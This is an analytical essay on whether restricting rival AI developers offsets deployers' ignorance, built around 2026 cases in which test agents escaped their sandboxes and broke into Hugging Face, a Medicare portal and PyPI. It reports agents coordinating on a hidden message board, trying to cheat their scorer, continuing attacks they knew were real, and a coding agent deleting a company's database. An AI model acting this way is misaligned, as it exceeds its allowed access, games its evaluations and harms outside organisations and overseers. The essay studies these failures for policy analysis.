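# Whether restricting AI competitors can make up for ignorance among the people who deploy AI

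## What does restricting competitors mean, and which ignorance is it meant to offset?

People who deploy AI often know little about what a system can do or how it fails, and this ignorance causes some of AI's harm. One proposed response is for a government or a leading company to hold back rival developers, through export controls, denied access or outright exclusion, so that the leading developer has time to be careful. This does not itself make the people who deploy AI better informed. In the American debate of late 2026, the rival is nearly always China.

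In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems, with controls meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, gained internet access despite these controls, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. A research model that OpenAI used only internally did most of this.

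*If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that Chinese developers were six to seven months behind American ones. It would add two more months because American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months before release. People in this debate call such a distance a *lead* and the most capable models at a given time the *frontier*. OpenAI misjudged its model even though it had a lead over China. Would a longer lead have helped?

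The answer depends partly on who was ignorant. A *developer* is an organisation that trains AI models, whether or not it sells them. A *deployer* uses a model. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines the term similarly, as any person or body using an AI system under its authority, except for personal non-professional use. OpenAI was both developer and deployer in July. A developer that tests a model by running it on real machines may be the most exposed deployer of all, because it runs the newest model with some of the usual safeguards off.

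PocketOS, an American company whose software handles bookings for car rental firms, was only a deployer. It used an AI coding agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, and the agent deleted the company's live database and latest backups in nine seconds. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports founder Jeremy Crane's account. Anthropic, an American rival of OpenAI, had trained the model; Anysphere had built it into the coding tool Cursor; and Railway hosted the data. Crane had bought the best model on the market and written safety rules for it. He could not have learned what he was missing from the state of competition between developers.

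### Four kinds of ignorance

These deployers were partly ignorant of what their models could do. OpenAI relied on its isolation, and its models found a previously unknown flaw in it. Safety testing always starts with this kind of ignorance. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a model is tested before release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of". Testing does not remove all of the ignorance, even with more time in the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes systematic evaluations of agents' reliability as limited and unstandardised, and adds that some faults may appear only in real-world use.

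A deployer can also be ignorant of how the system is set up. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs of its Claude models and found six, across three incidents, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open, and neither company knew. In one incident, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it before PyPI's defences removed it about an hour later.

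Anthropic could have measured Claude's hacking skill perfectly and still had this accident. It says that validating every route to the internet beforehand would have helped expose the problem. Crane's trouble at PocketOS had partly the same cause. He didn't know that Railway stored the backups in the same volume as the data, although Railway had documented this. Ignorance of how a system is set up is specific to each deployment and often easy to fix, so an afternoon of careful checking may reduce it more than a year's lead over China would.

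Deployers can also be ignorant of the size of the risk, which the EU AI Act defines as the probability of harm combined with its severity. They can know the facts and still weigh them wrongly. On 27 June, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They had seen the behaviour but, judging by what followed, underrated what it could lead to.

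Ignorance of one's own ignorance is the hardest kind to cure. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were the attackers until 20 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, but it did not begin to look for them until 23 July, two days after OpenAI went public. A deployer can use spare time to close a gap in its knowledge, but if it doesn't see the gap, it will spend the time on something else. Anthropic started searching because of a competitor's disclosure, and a longer lead over competitors would not have given it that reason to search.

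Knowingly cutting corners differs from all of these. A company may understand that its tests are incomplete and release the model anyway because a rival is about to release one. That is *race pressure*, the incentive to drop precautions so as not to be overtaken. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as being in a kind of prisoner's dilemma. He explains that neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage, and that both are preparing to sell shares to the public.

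A rough way to tell ignorance from corner-cutting is to ask whether the deployer would act differently if it had the missing fact. If so, it was ignorant, and if not, the problem is its incentives. The two overlap in practice, since a company in a hurry tests less and therefore knows less, and the decision of 27 June to let the evaluation run, taken by itself, would fit either description. The distinction still matters because restricting a rival changes incentives. It can help a company that knows better but feels too much competitive pressure to act on what it knows. A company that does not know better first has to learn what it is missing, and restricting its rivals does not provide that knowledge.

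### Four policies

"Slowing AI down" covers policies that differ in whom they slow.

One way to restrict competitors is to deny them the inputs they need, above all advanced chips. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, extended its chip rules to computing power that foreign companies rent remotely. BIS (2026) wants to stop these companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing controls. Under the rule, anyone who knows that certain chips are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power needs a licence (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

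Another way to restrict competitors is to exclude them from a market by licence, ban or merger. The US Defense Department and other agencies already bar Chinese models from government systems, and MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, expects wider bans unless the two countries change direction. A merger has the same effect when the leading company buys a competitor and shuts its programme down. MacCarthy also describes a de facto licensing regime for American models, in which US authorities decide which ones the public may have. A licence excludes competitors if some developers can get it and others cannot, whereas applying the same conditions to everybody is a different policy.

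A developer can also practise *self-restraint*, slowing itself without requiring the same of others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company paused its testing after the July incident while it improved the isolation of its test environments (The Straits Times, *Anthropic’s models gained unauthorised ‘real-world’ access during testing*, 2026).

Finally, a *common limit* is a rule on speed or capability that binds every developer, including those who propose it. In a step toward such a limit, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in the summer of 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for *pacing* the frontier, which means slowing gains in capability so that safety work and institutions can keep up.

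Strictly speaking, only denial of inputs and exclusion restrict competitors, because they slow somebody else and leave the restricting party free to advance. Actual proposals combine these two policies with others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), voluntarily commits his company to admitting outside evaluators whether or not others do, and asks for common limits, coordinated among companies in democratic countries and later, if possible, worldwide. But he also wants to keep the democracies' lead over China as large as possible, partly through tighter chip controls. To an American company this plan may look like a rule for everyone. Ma Jihua, a telecom industry expert, told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running" (*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

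### What would count as an offset

Restricting competitors offsets deployers' ignorance only if it reduces total risk even though deployers know no more at the outset than before. They may learn later, and much of the case for restriction rests on the hope that they will. But if a government restricts China and also pays for better training of deployers, the benefits of the training do not count in favour of the restriction.

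Total risk includes the risk from both the leader's and the rival's deployments. Suppose, for illustration, that ill-informed deployment gives the leading developer a 3 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year and its rival a 2 per cent chance, independently of each other. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (0.97 × 0.98), or about 4.9 per cent. A restriction then cuts the rival's figure to 1 per cent. If the leader carries on as before, the total falls to about 4.0 per cent, so the restriction offsets some of the risk from ignorance even though nobody has learned anything. If the leader uses its freedom to move faster and its own figure rises to 4.5 per cent, the total rises to about 5.5 per cent, which is higher than before the restriction.

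The count also has to cover more than a year. The *hazard* is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that none has happened yet. A restriction may lower the hazard while it lasts. If the hazard then rises to the level it would have reached without the restriction, and stays there as long as it would have, the restriction has only delayed most of the danger.

The main argument for restriction is that it slows the rival, so the leading developer is less afraid of losing its place and slows down too. The leader then uses the time to learn what its systems do and how they go wrong, and deployment improves. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, heard the first half of this argument from several people in Washington, who wanted stricter controls on China so that the United States could "be more comfortable with pacing".

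Each step can fail even if the others hold. The rival may get around the restriction, for instance by *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The leader may not slow down. Amodei told the interviewer Jordan Schneider that if the United States and China were about even, it would make sense for both to keep advancing the technology. That does not show that a country well ahead would stop, and when Qian asked how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer (*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). China is also not the only competitor. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry, writes that Anthropic is "currently winning that AI race" and beating OpenAI. Chip controls on China do not reduce the competitive pressure between these two American companies.

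If the leader does slow down, it still has to use the time well. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He believes current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. He may be right, but what a developer learns must also reach the people who use its models. Crane lost his backups over a fact that his supplier had already written down but that hadn't reached whoever made the decision.

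Each step can hold partly, so a weak step reduces the benefit without necessarily defeating the whole argument. If four steps each had a 70% chance of holding, independently of one another, all four would hold about a quarter of the time.

A shorter argument avoids most of this. With fewer developers at the frontier, fewer organisations can make a mistake with the most powerful models, which can reduce risk even if the leader doesn't slow down or learn anything. This explains the fall from 4.9 to 4.0 per cent in the numerical example. But the argument assumes that the leader adds no risk by taking over the rival's customers or speeding up. It also covers only developers, while deployers make many of the mistakes and their number may not fall. If the excluded developer has already published an *open-weight* model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, people can keep using it whatever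 happens to the company.

At the end of 2026, the fullest case for restriction comes from Amodei and from his company, Anthropic, in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*. The Trump administration has also tightened controls on China, but the president rejects the slowdown that Amodei wants the lead to make possible (Business Standard, *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China*, 2026). Among the opponents, the Chinese experts in the Global Times see an attempt to contain their country, while MacCarthy warns that bans would be costly for American companies that rely on Chinese models. Qian objects to the reasoning itself, because "get ahead first" may become a permanent excuse for never regulating the speed of development.

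## How much harm has come from what deployers did not know?

Restricting competitors can at best move a developer closer to having none. If the developer would have made the same mistake with no competitors, restricting them would not have prevented the accident. Operators who knew more might have prevented it. Some accidents may need both hurry and ignorance, and either change could have prevented those. Both conclusions are judgements about events that did not happen.

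The test fits the 2026 incidents in which developers' own agents entered outside systems during training or testing. Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of their own incidents. The dates for Google come from Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. The dates for the breach of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament.

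| Developer and systems entered | When the agents got in | Who noticed first | When the developer knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Anthropic, searching old test records | 23–24 July |
| Google: three companies | May | Irregular, the firm running the tests | Late July |
| OpenAI: Medicare statistics portal | 18 June (US time) | OpenAI, searching old runs | By 12 August |
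| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July |

Hugging Face is the only victim known to have noticed without being told.

### Mistakes a company without rivals could also make

Anthropic's case is the clearest example of ignorance, because neither the company nor Irregular knew that the test machines were online. Claude got into real systems through weak passwords and similar basic faults, which took no great skill. In the worst of the three incidents, it reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. The two victims that Anthropic managed to contact had not detected anything.

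Operators who knew about the connection would have closed it, so better knowledge would almost certainly have prevented the harm. Anthropic could have found out from the records of the April runs in its own files, and once it started looking, it found all three incidents by the next day. Competition with OpenAI and Google may have delayed the search, if it kept staff too busy with the next model to read old test logs. But a misunderstanding with a contractor about whether a connection is closed is an ordinary fault that could also happen at a company with no competitors.

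Irregular also ran the tests in which Google's agents broke into three companies' systems. The test system was again open to the internet, and the made-up target shared its name with a real company, as in one of Anthropic's tests. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) attributes the breaches to a misconfiguration by the testing partner. *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* (Hindustan Times) reports that Irregular had also been involved in similar incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed. Four competing developers had used the same testing firm, so one oversight there could affect several of them at once.

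Removing Google's rivals would not have fixed Irregular's set-up, and it might have delayed the discovery. OpenAI's public admission on 21 July prompted Anthropic to begin a search, which Irregular joined. By the end of the month Irregular had told Google about the May breaches, and it may well have done so because of the search. A developer with no competitors would have had nobody else's disclosures to learn from. Unlike OpenAI, Google kept the breaches private because, it said, they had caused no damage. It confirmed them only when the Wall Street Journal asked in September.

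The Medicare breach began when OpenAI asked an internal agent, running without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records.

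OpenAI did not know about the breach for nearly eight weeks. Once it knew, it took another four weeks to email a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

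Better-informed operators would have prevented the breach if they had foreseen that an agent blocked at one website might break into another. An alarm alone might have come too late. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon as saying that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that this had allowed it to alert the New South Wales government to a later hack within 48 hours. The alarm cut the delay from weeks to days but did not prevent the hack.

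OpenAI's detection got much faster between June and October, even though nobody had removed its competitors. Competition may have been one reason OpenAI had not installed the alarm earlier, but the company evidently did not need a restriction on competitors to install it.

### Where the causes run together

The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify, because people at OpenAI already knew many of the relevant facts. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining internet access that the rules did not allow. On 27 June the on-call staff let an evaluation continue despite an alert. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service, and they took it offline. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, but the agents regained internet access the next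 day.

According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July response did not know that the message board existed or what the agents' communication meant. If they had known, they would probably have kept the tests off for longer. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Particular people lacked this information, and another team in the same company could have given it to them in a phone call.

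Race pressure could explain the quick restart. A company with no rival about to release a model might have waited a month while someone read the agents' messages. But a team that believed it had fixed the problem might also have restarted after two days. OpenAI attributes the misconduct to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. It doesn't mention hurry, but a company explaining itself to customers and regulators is unlikely to, so its account can't establish whether race pressure played a part.

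The agents' own conduct further complicates the answer. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

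Many of these agents were working on problems that had no solution. They looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. The test's creators had not meant to include impossible tasks, which can be hard to identify. The operators therefore did not know that they had given many agents impossible tasks, and the agents reacted badly to them.

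OpenAI later found that attempts to probe the test system had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, and that training had reinforced the behaviour. The model's apparent misconduct therefore came partly from a problem that OpenAI had not caught in time. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI missed it for lack of time, money or suspicion.

OpenAI and Anthropic had also deliberately switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. When OpenAI later tested the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT, it found that they could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Leaving them out was reasonable if the test environment was secure, but the companies were wrong to think it was.

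Anthropic's three models show how much a model's conduct can matter when operators make the same mistake. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, but then convinced itself again that everything was simulated. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic says its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a failure to make the model behave as intended). That description suits the company, since a badly configured network sounds less alarming than a model that knowingly attacks a stranger. Anthropic itself warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

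This makes it hard to divide the blame into percentages. Suppose ten accidents each needed both a careless set-up and a model that kept going. Better set-ups would have prevented all ten, and so would better models. Each cause accounts for 100 per cent of the harm, so the shares add up to 200 per cent. If haste caused the careless set-ups, it also accounts for 100 per cent, and the total rises to 300. A claim that human error caused a certain share of AI harm means little unless the reader also knows which other causes overlap with it.

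METR's independent investigation is good evidence of what the agents did, but the public still depends mostly on OpenAI for what its staff knew and why they restarted the tests. METR's team had six days at OpenAI and examined mainly the week from 7 to 13 July. Its remit did not cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the team had so much material that it left much of the reading to AI agents, which it called often unreliable. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), citing the New York Times, complained that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit. The investigators took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models and described the company as very forthcoming.

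### Deployers who only use AI

Most deployers never train a model and, like PocketOS with its coding agent, do not compete with frontier developers. Competition between suppliers can still hurt them if a supplier rushes to sell a product with poor safeguards.

Experiments give a better idea of how ordinary users go wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors got unaltered advice, and the other half got advice in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the cases. The first group scored about 85 per cent on average and the second about 73 per cent, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

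If the whole loss fell on the three altered cases, the doctors lost about 28 points on each. That is a large effect for people with both medical and AI training. However, the trial was small, and real advice does not go wrong in half of all cases. If it were wrong in one case out of twenty, a loss of 28 points in that case would lower the average score by 1.4 points, and good advice in the other nineteen might more than make up for it. The trial shows that wrong advice can mislead trained doctors, but not how many patients have been harmed as a result.

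People can also fail to get help that a system is able to give. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios to assess, and randomly assigned them to use either one of three AI models or whatever source they would normally use. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. The people using them did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than the control group. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Still, a hospital that tested only the model would have learned very little about how its patients would fare when using it.

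Users may not notice that anything is wrong. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) had 246 people solve twenty logic problems from an American law school admission test with ChatGPT. They scored about 3 points better than a comparison population without AI, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. The comparison was not randomised, so the gain is less certain than the overconfidence. People who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately, which suggests that knowing about AI in general is not the same as knowing when one has made a mistake.

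In all three experiments, the problem arose in how users dealt with the answers they got, and the number of companies building frontier models did not affect it. The studies measured mistakes on set exercises, so their results cannot be added to the break-ins to get a total for harm.

### What the incident counts leave out

Public databases of AI incidents can combine human error and model behaviour into a single cause. The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, does this in its entry on the Anthropic case, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). An AI system wrote the entry's summary. The entry treats the case as a malfunction of the models that resulted from misconfigured test environments. Counting such entries would show how many cases had reached the monitor, but not what share of the harm came from human error.

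Better records would help up to a point. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, so that investigators can work out which factors mattered. But a log that shows an alert arrived on 27 June is less likely to show whether the person who dismissed it was thinking about a competitor's release date.

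The bigger problem is that nobody can count incidents that stay hidden. There are only four victims for which the record shows whether they had noticed the incident themselves. Hugging Face had, but Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not. Four cases are far too few to establish a rate, but if one in four were typical, a developer that never searched its own records would have one publicly known incident for every four that had happened.

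A developer that looks for problems may still not disclose what it finds. OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. Outside researchers pieced the episode together from the site's edit history, and OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026)). Fortune (2026) reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to stay silent. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so.

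The number of known cases has risen quickly as OpenAI has searched for them. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). OpenAI said that the break-in at Hugging Face remained the most severe case it had found, and that in some others its models had used internet access in unintended ways or lacked what it now considers ideal restrictions (Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026)). The search is incomplete because it goes back only to November 2025 (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026)). METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI developers, according to The Decoder.

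Serious incidents may still be rare in proportion to use. Anthropic's six harmful runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500. But in those tests Claude could have reached the internet and ran without the public product's safeguards, so the rate should not be applied to ordinary office use. The true rate in the tests would also be higher if the review missed any harmful runs.

The direct damage on record is modest. It includes stolen credentials, several hundred rows of one company's data, four private code repositories at Hugging Face, some unpublished health statistics and PocketOS's deleted files. Finding out what happened may have cost more than some of the damage. OpenAI says it is spending over $500,000 a day on its review, which would come to about $45 million in three months. More capable agents could do more damage than this in the weeks before anyone notices.

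Incident counts are an even worse guide to which developers are dangerous. A company that searches millions of records and publishes what it finds will look more careless than one that does neither. The long list of American incidents therefore does not show that American developers are worse informed than Chinese ones, even if the Chinese list is shorter. Anyone who wants to restrict a rival on the grounds that its deployments are especially risky needs other evidence.

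## Do fewer developers mean fewer ill-informed deployments?

The case for having fewer frontier developers is strongest when each can release a dangerous system without the others' consent. With more developers, it is more likely that at least one will misjudge the danger and release such a system.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits from England in 1859. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but had not. Austin, who was the least worried, thought that a few "could do little harm", and he in effect made the decision for the whole continent. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

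The argument assumes that any of several parties can take a step without the others' agreement, and that the step does the same good or harm whoever takes it. It also assumes that each party relies on its own judgement, going ahead if it expects more good than harm, and that these judgements contain independent random errors, some too hopeful and some too gloomy. If the step is in fact harmful, it will still happen if just one party's error is hopeful enough.

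Ill-informed deployments can happen even if no developer is greedy or biased. Armstrong (2016) notes a similar problem with auctions in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*. The winner may have paid too much, since everybody else thought the item was worth less. Asking more people usually improves the average estimate, but it pushes the highest estimate further above the truth, and the highest estimate determines whether anyone deploys the AI.

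In the paper's model, V* is the true value of the step, which is negative if the step is harmful. Each party estimates V* with a random error, and F(x) is the chance that the error is at most x. A party therefore mistakes a harmful step for a beneficial one with probability p = 1 − F(−V*), and the chance that at least one of N parties does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the errors are normally distributed and V* is one standard deviation below zero, p is about 16 per cent. The chance that at least one party goes ahead is then about 50 per cent with four parties and 58 per cent with five.

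For AI, suppose that each developer has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a certain dangerous system safe.

| Situation | Chance that somebody releases the system |
|---|---|
| Five developers, independent errors | 41% |
| Four developers, independent errors | 34% |
| Two developers, independent errors | 19% |
| One developer | 10% |
| Five developers, each one's error rate halved to 5% | 23% |
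| Five developers, all with the same blind spot | 10% |
| Five developers, independent errors, release only by majority vote | 0.9% |

The fall from 41 to 10 per cent is the best case for exclusion, and real restrictions are likely to achieve less. If chip controls stopped one developer out of five, the risk would fall only to 34 per cent. Halving the error rate at all five would reduce the risk more than removing two of them, which would leave it at 27 per cent. The formula also holds each developer's error rate fixed, although the number of rivals may affect how carefully each one works.

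Bostrom and colleagues want each party to become less willing to act alone, by sharing information, demanding a larger apparent benefit, or deferring to a law or a vote. They do not propose reducing the number of parties. Their closest equivalent to leaving one developer in charge is a deliberately silly rule that lets the tallest person decide. They write that this rule lifts the curse but gives no protection against the tallest person's own mistakes. A majority vote does protect against one person's mistakes, because three of the five must be wrong at once for it to fail. Excluding rivals removes this protection because their judgement is no longer used.

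Parties who know about the curse can also correct for it. The essay *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* applies a standard result from the theory of juries. Suppose fifteen people can each start a project, and each person's first impression of it is right 75 per cent of the time. If they all trust their impressions, at least one will start a harmful project 99 per cent of the time. But each person's choice matters only if the other fourteen have held back, which suggests that they saw something wrong. If people allow for this, they will act on a good impression only about 15 per cent of the time, and by the essay's formula the risk that someone starts a harmful project falls to about 43 per cent, which is still high. The calculation also assumes that developers treat their rivals' hesitation as a warning, but a company in a race may see it as a chance to get ahead.

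### Do developers make their mistakes independently?

The incidents of 2026 cast doubt on whether developers make every kind of mistake independently. Within a few months of one another, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all wrongly believed that their test environments were secure. If five developers each had an independent 10 per cent chance of making this mistake, three or more would make it less than 1 per cent of the time. Either the mistakes had common causes or the chance was far higher than 10 per cent. At least two of the developers, Anthropic and Google, shared a testing firm.

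Removing one developer does little to reduce the chance that somebody errs if developers' errors share the same causes or if the error rate is high. If each developer has an independent 50 per cent chance of making a bad release, the chance of at least one is 97 per cent with five developers, 94 per cent with four and still 50 per cent with one. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) say in a footnote to *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, that if optimism skews everybody's judgement, a single party may well go ahead with something very harmful. A company that needs the revenue from its next model has a reason to be optimistic.

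The developers' risks are probably partly independent and partly due to a shared blind spot. Suppose about half of each developer's 10 per cent risk comes from the shared blind spot and the rest from its own mistakes. The overall risk is then about 28 per cent with five developers and 15 per cent with two. Excluding developers still reduces the risk in this case, but by less than the simple formula suggests.

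Chinese and American AI models may have more faults in common than the countries' political distance suggests. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of copying Claude, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. A model trained on Claude's answers may have picked up some of Claude's weaknesses.

When developers share a blind spot, their number is irrelevant only if one bad release is as harmful as five. That may be true of an irreversible disaster, where the first release does all the damage, but smaller harms add up. If a shared blind spot leads five developers to release a flawed system one time in ten, they average half a flawed release per decision, while a single developer would average a tenth. Excluding four of them therefore still reduces the harm, provided the remaining developer does not take over their customers. If it does, just as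 many people will use a flawed system.

### Which developers go, and how many deployers stay

Developers also differ in how careful they are, so it matters which ones a restriction removes. Suppose four developers each err 5 per cent of the time and a fifth errs 30 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them errs is 43 per cent. Removing the careless developer lowers this to 19 per cent, while removing one of the careful ones lowers it only to 40 per cent.

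Chip controls restrict developers by nationality, which is a useful guide to carelessness only if Chinese developers are more careless than others. A merger is more likely to remove a company because it is short of money than because it is careless. Licensing could favour careful developers if the authorities granted licences based on test results. The paper's model can't help choose among these policies, because it treats all parties as equally prone to error.

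New developers may also replace the excluded ones. In mid-2026 Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese company Moonshot all released competitive new models within eight days. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* concluded that there might eventually be six or more frontier developers instead of two or three. With six, the risk in the example is 47 per cent, and excluding Moonshot would lower it only to 41 per cent.

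For everyday accidents, the number of deployers matters more than the number of developers. Suppose 1,000 companies use AI agents, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of a serious accident because it doesn't understand its own set-up. The chance of at least one accident in a year is 63 per cent, whether the companies buy from one supplier or five. PocketOS's backups would have been just as exposed if there had been only one supplier.

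Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards, and it takes only one person who sees no danger in doing so. One release can therefore create thousands of parties who can act alone, which is a better reason to worry about open-weight rivals than the number of developers. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropic's IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* cites a September survey of 200 companies in which open-weight models accounted for more than a third of business use, up from 23 per cent a year earlier, measured in tokens (the units of text that models process).

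Most of these companies presumably want a cheap model and don't plan to remove its safeguards. A ban would affect them as well as the few that do, and the law-abiding majority would be the first to switch to closed models.

### One well-guarded provider or several rivals

A single provider could install a safeguard once and protect every customer, including those who have never heard of the danger, so having fewer developers could make up for deployers' ignorance without reducing it. Anthropic has tried something of this kind with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security holes in software. It gave access only to selected partners, so that they could find and repair holes in critical systems. The Indian Express opinion piece *iMessage from Claude Mythos* objects that a private company should not decide who gets such a model. It also predicts that others will build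 one and show less restraint, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

But one provider's failure affects everybody who depends on it. An unauthorised group got hold of Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Tech Trenches, a blog whose author is sceptical of the company. Safeguards can also block legitimate users. Hugging Face could not use Claude to analyse the July attack because of Claude's restrictions on cybersecurity questions. The American Conservative reports that it turned instead to GLM, a Chinese open-weight model. If the American government had succeeded in excluding Chinese models, Hugging Face would have had to look elsewhere.

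Rivals can also find each other's faults, since they use different tests and have little reason to be lenient. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Anthropic found some of OpenAI's models more willing than Claude to go along with simulated misuse, while OpenAI found that Claude often declined to answer factual questions. In 2026, OpenAI's disclosure helped in an unplanned way by prompting Anthropic to look for its own break-ins.

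The arithmetic of the curse favours having several developers when the step in question is disclosing a flaw. If five developers know of the same flaw and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of disclosing it, the public has a 41 per cent chance of hearing about it, compared with 10 per cent if there is only one developer.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes this kind of objection further by appealing to history. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress seems to have come from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his peers with access presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that people may remember such mavericks' successes better than their failures. That is fair, but disclosing a fault is usually easier to justify than releasing a dangerous product,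 and a policy that removes developers removes potential sources of both disclosures and dangerous releases.

Mutual checking would have to be very good to cancel the risk that extra developers add. In the original example, five developers would be as safe as one only if they caught 79 per cent of one another's dangerous mistakes before any harm occurred. If a developer's four rivals checked its work independently, each would need about a one-in-three chance of catching a given mistake. Neither of the two examples of checking is evidence of such a rate, because the 2025 exchange covered models that were already public and the 2026 disclosures came after the break-ins.

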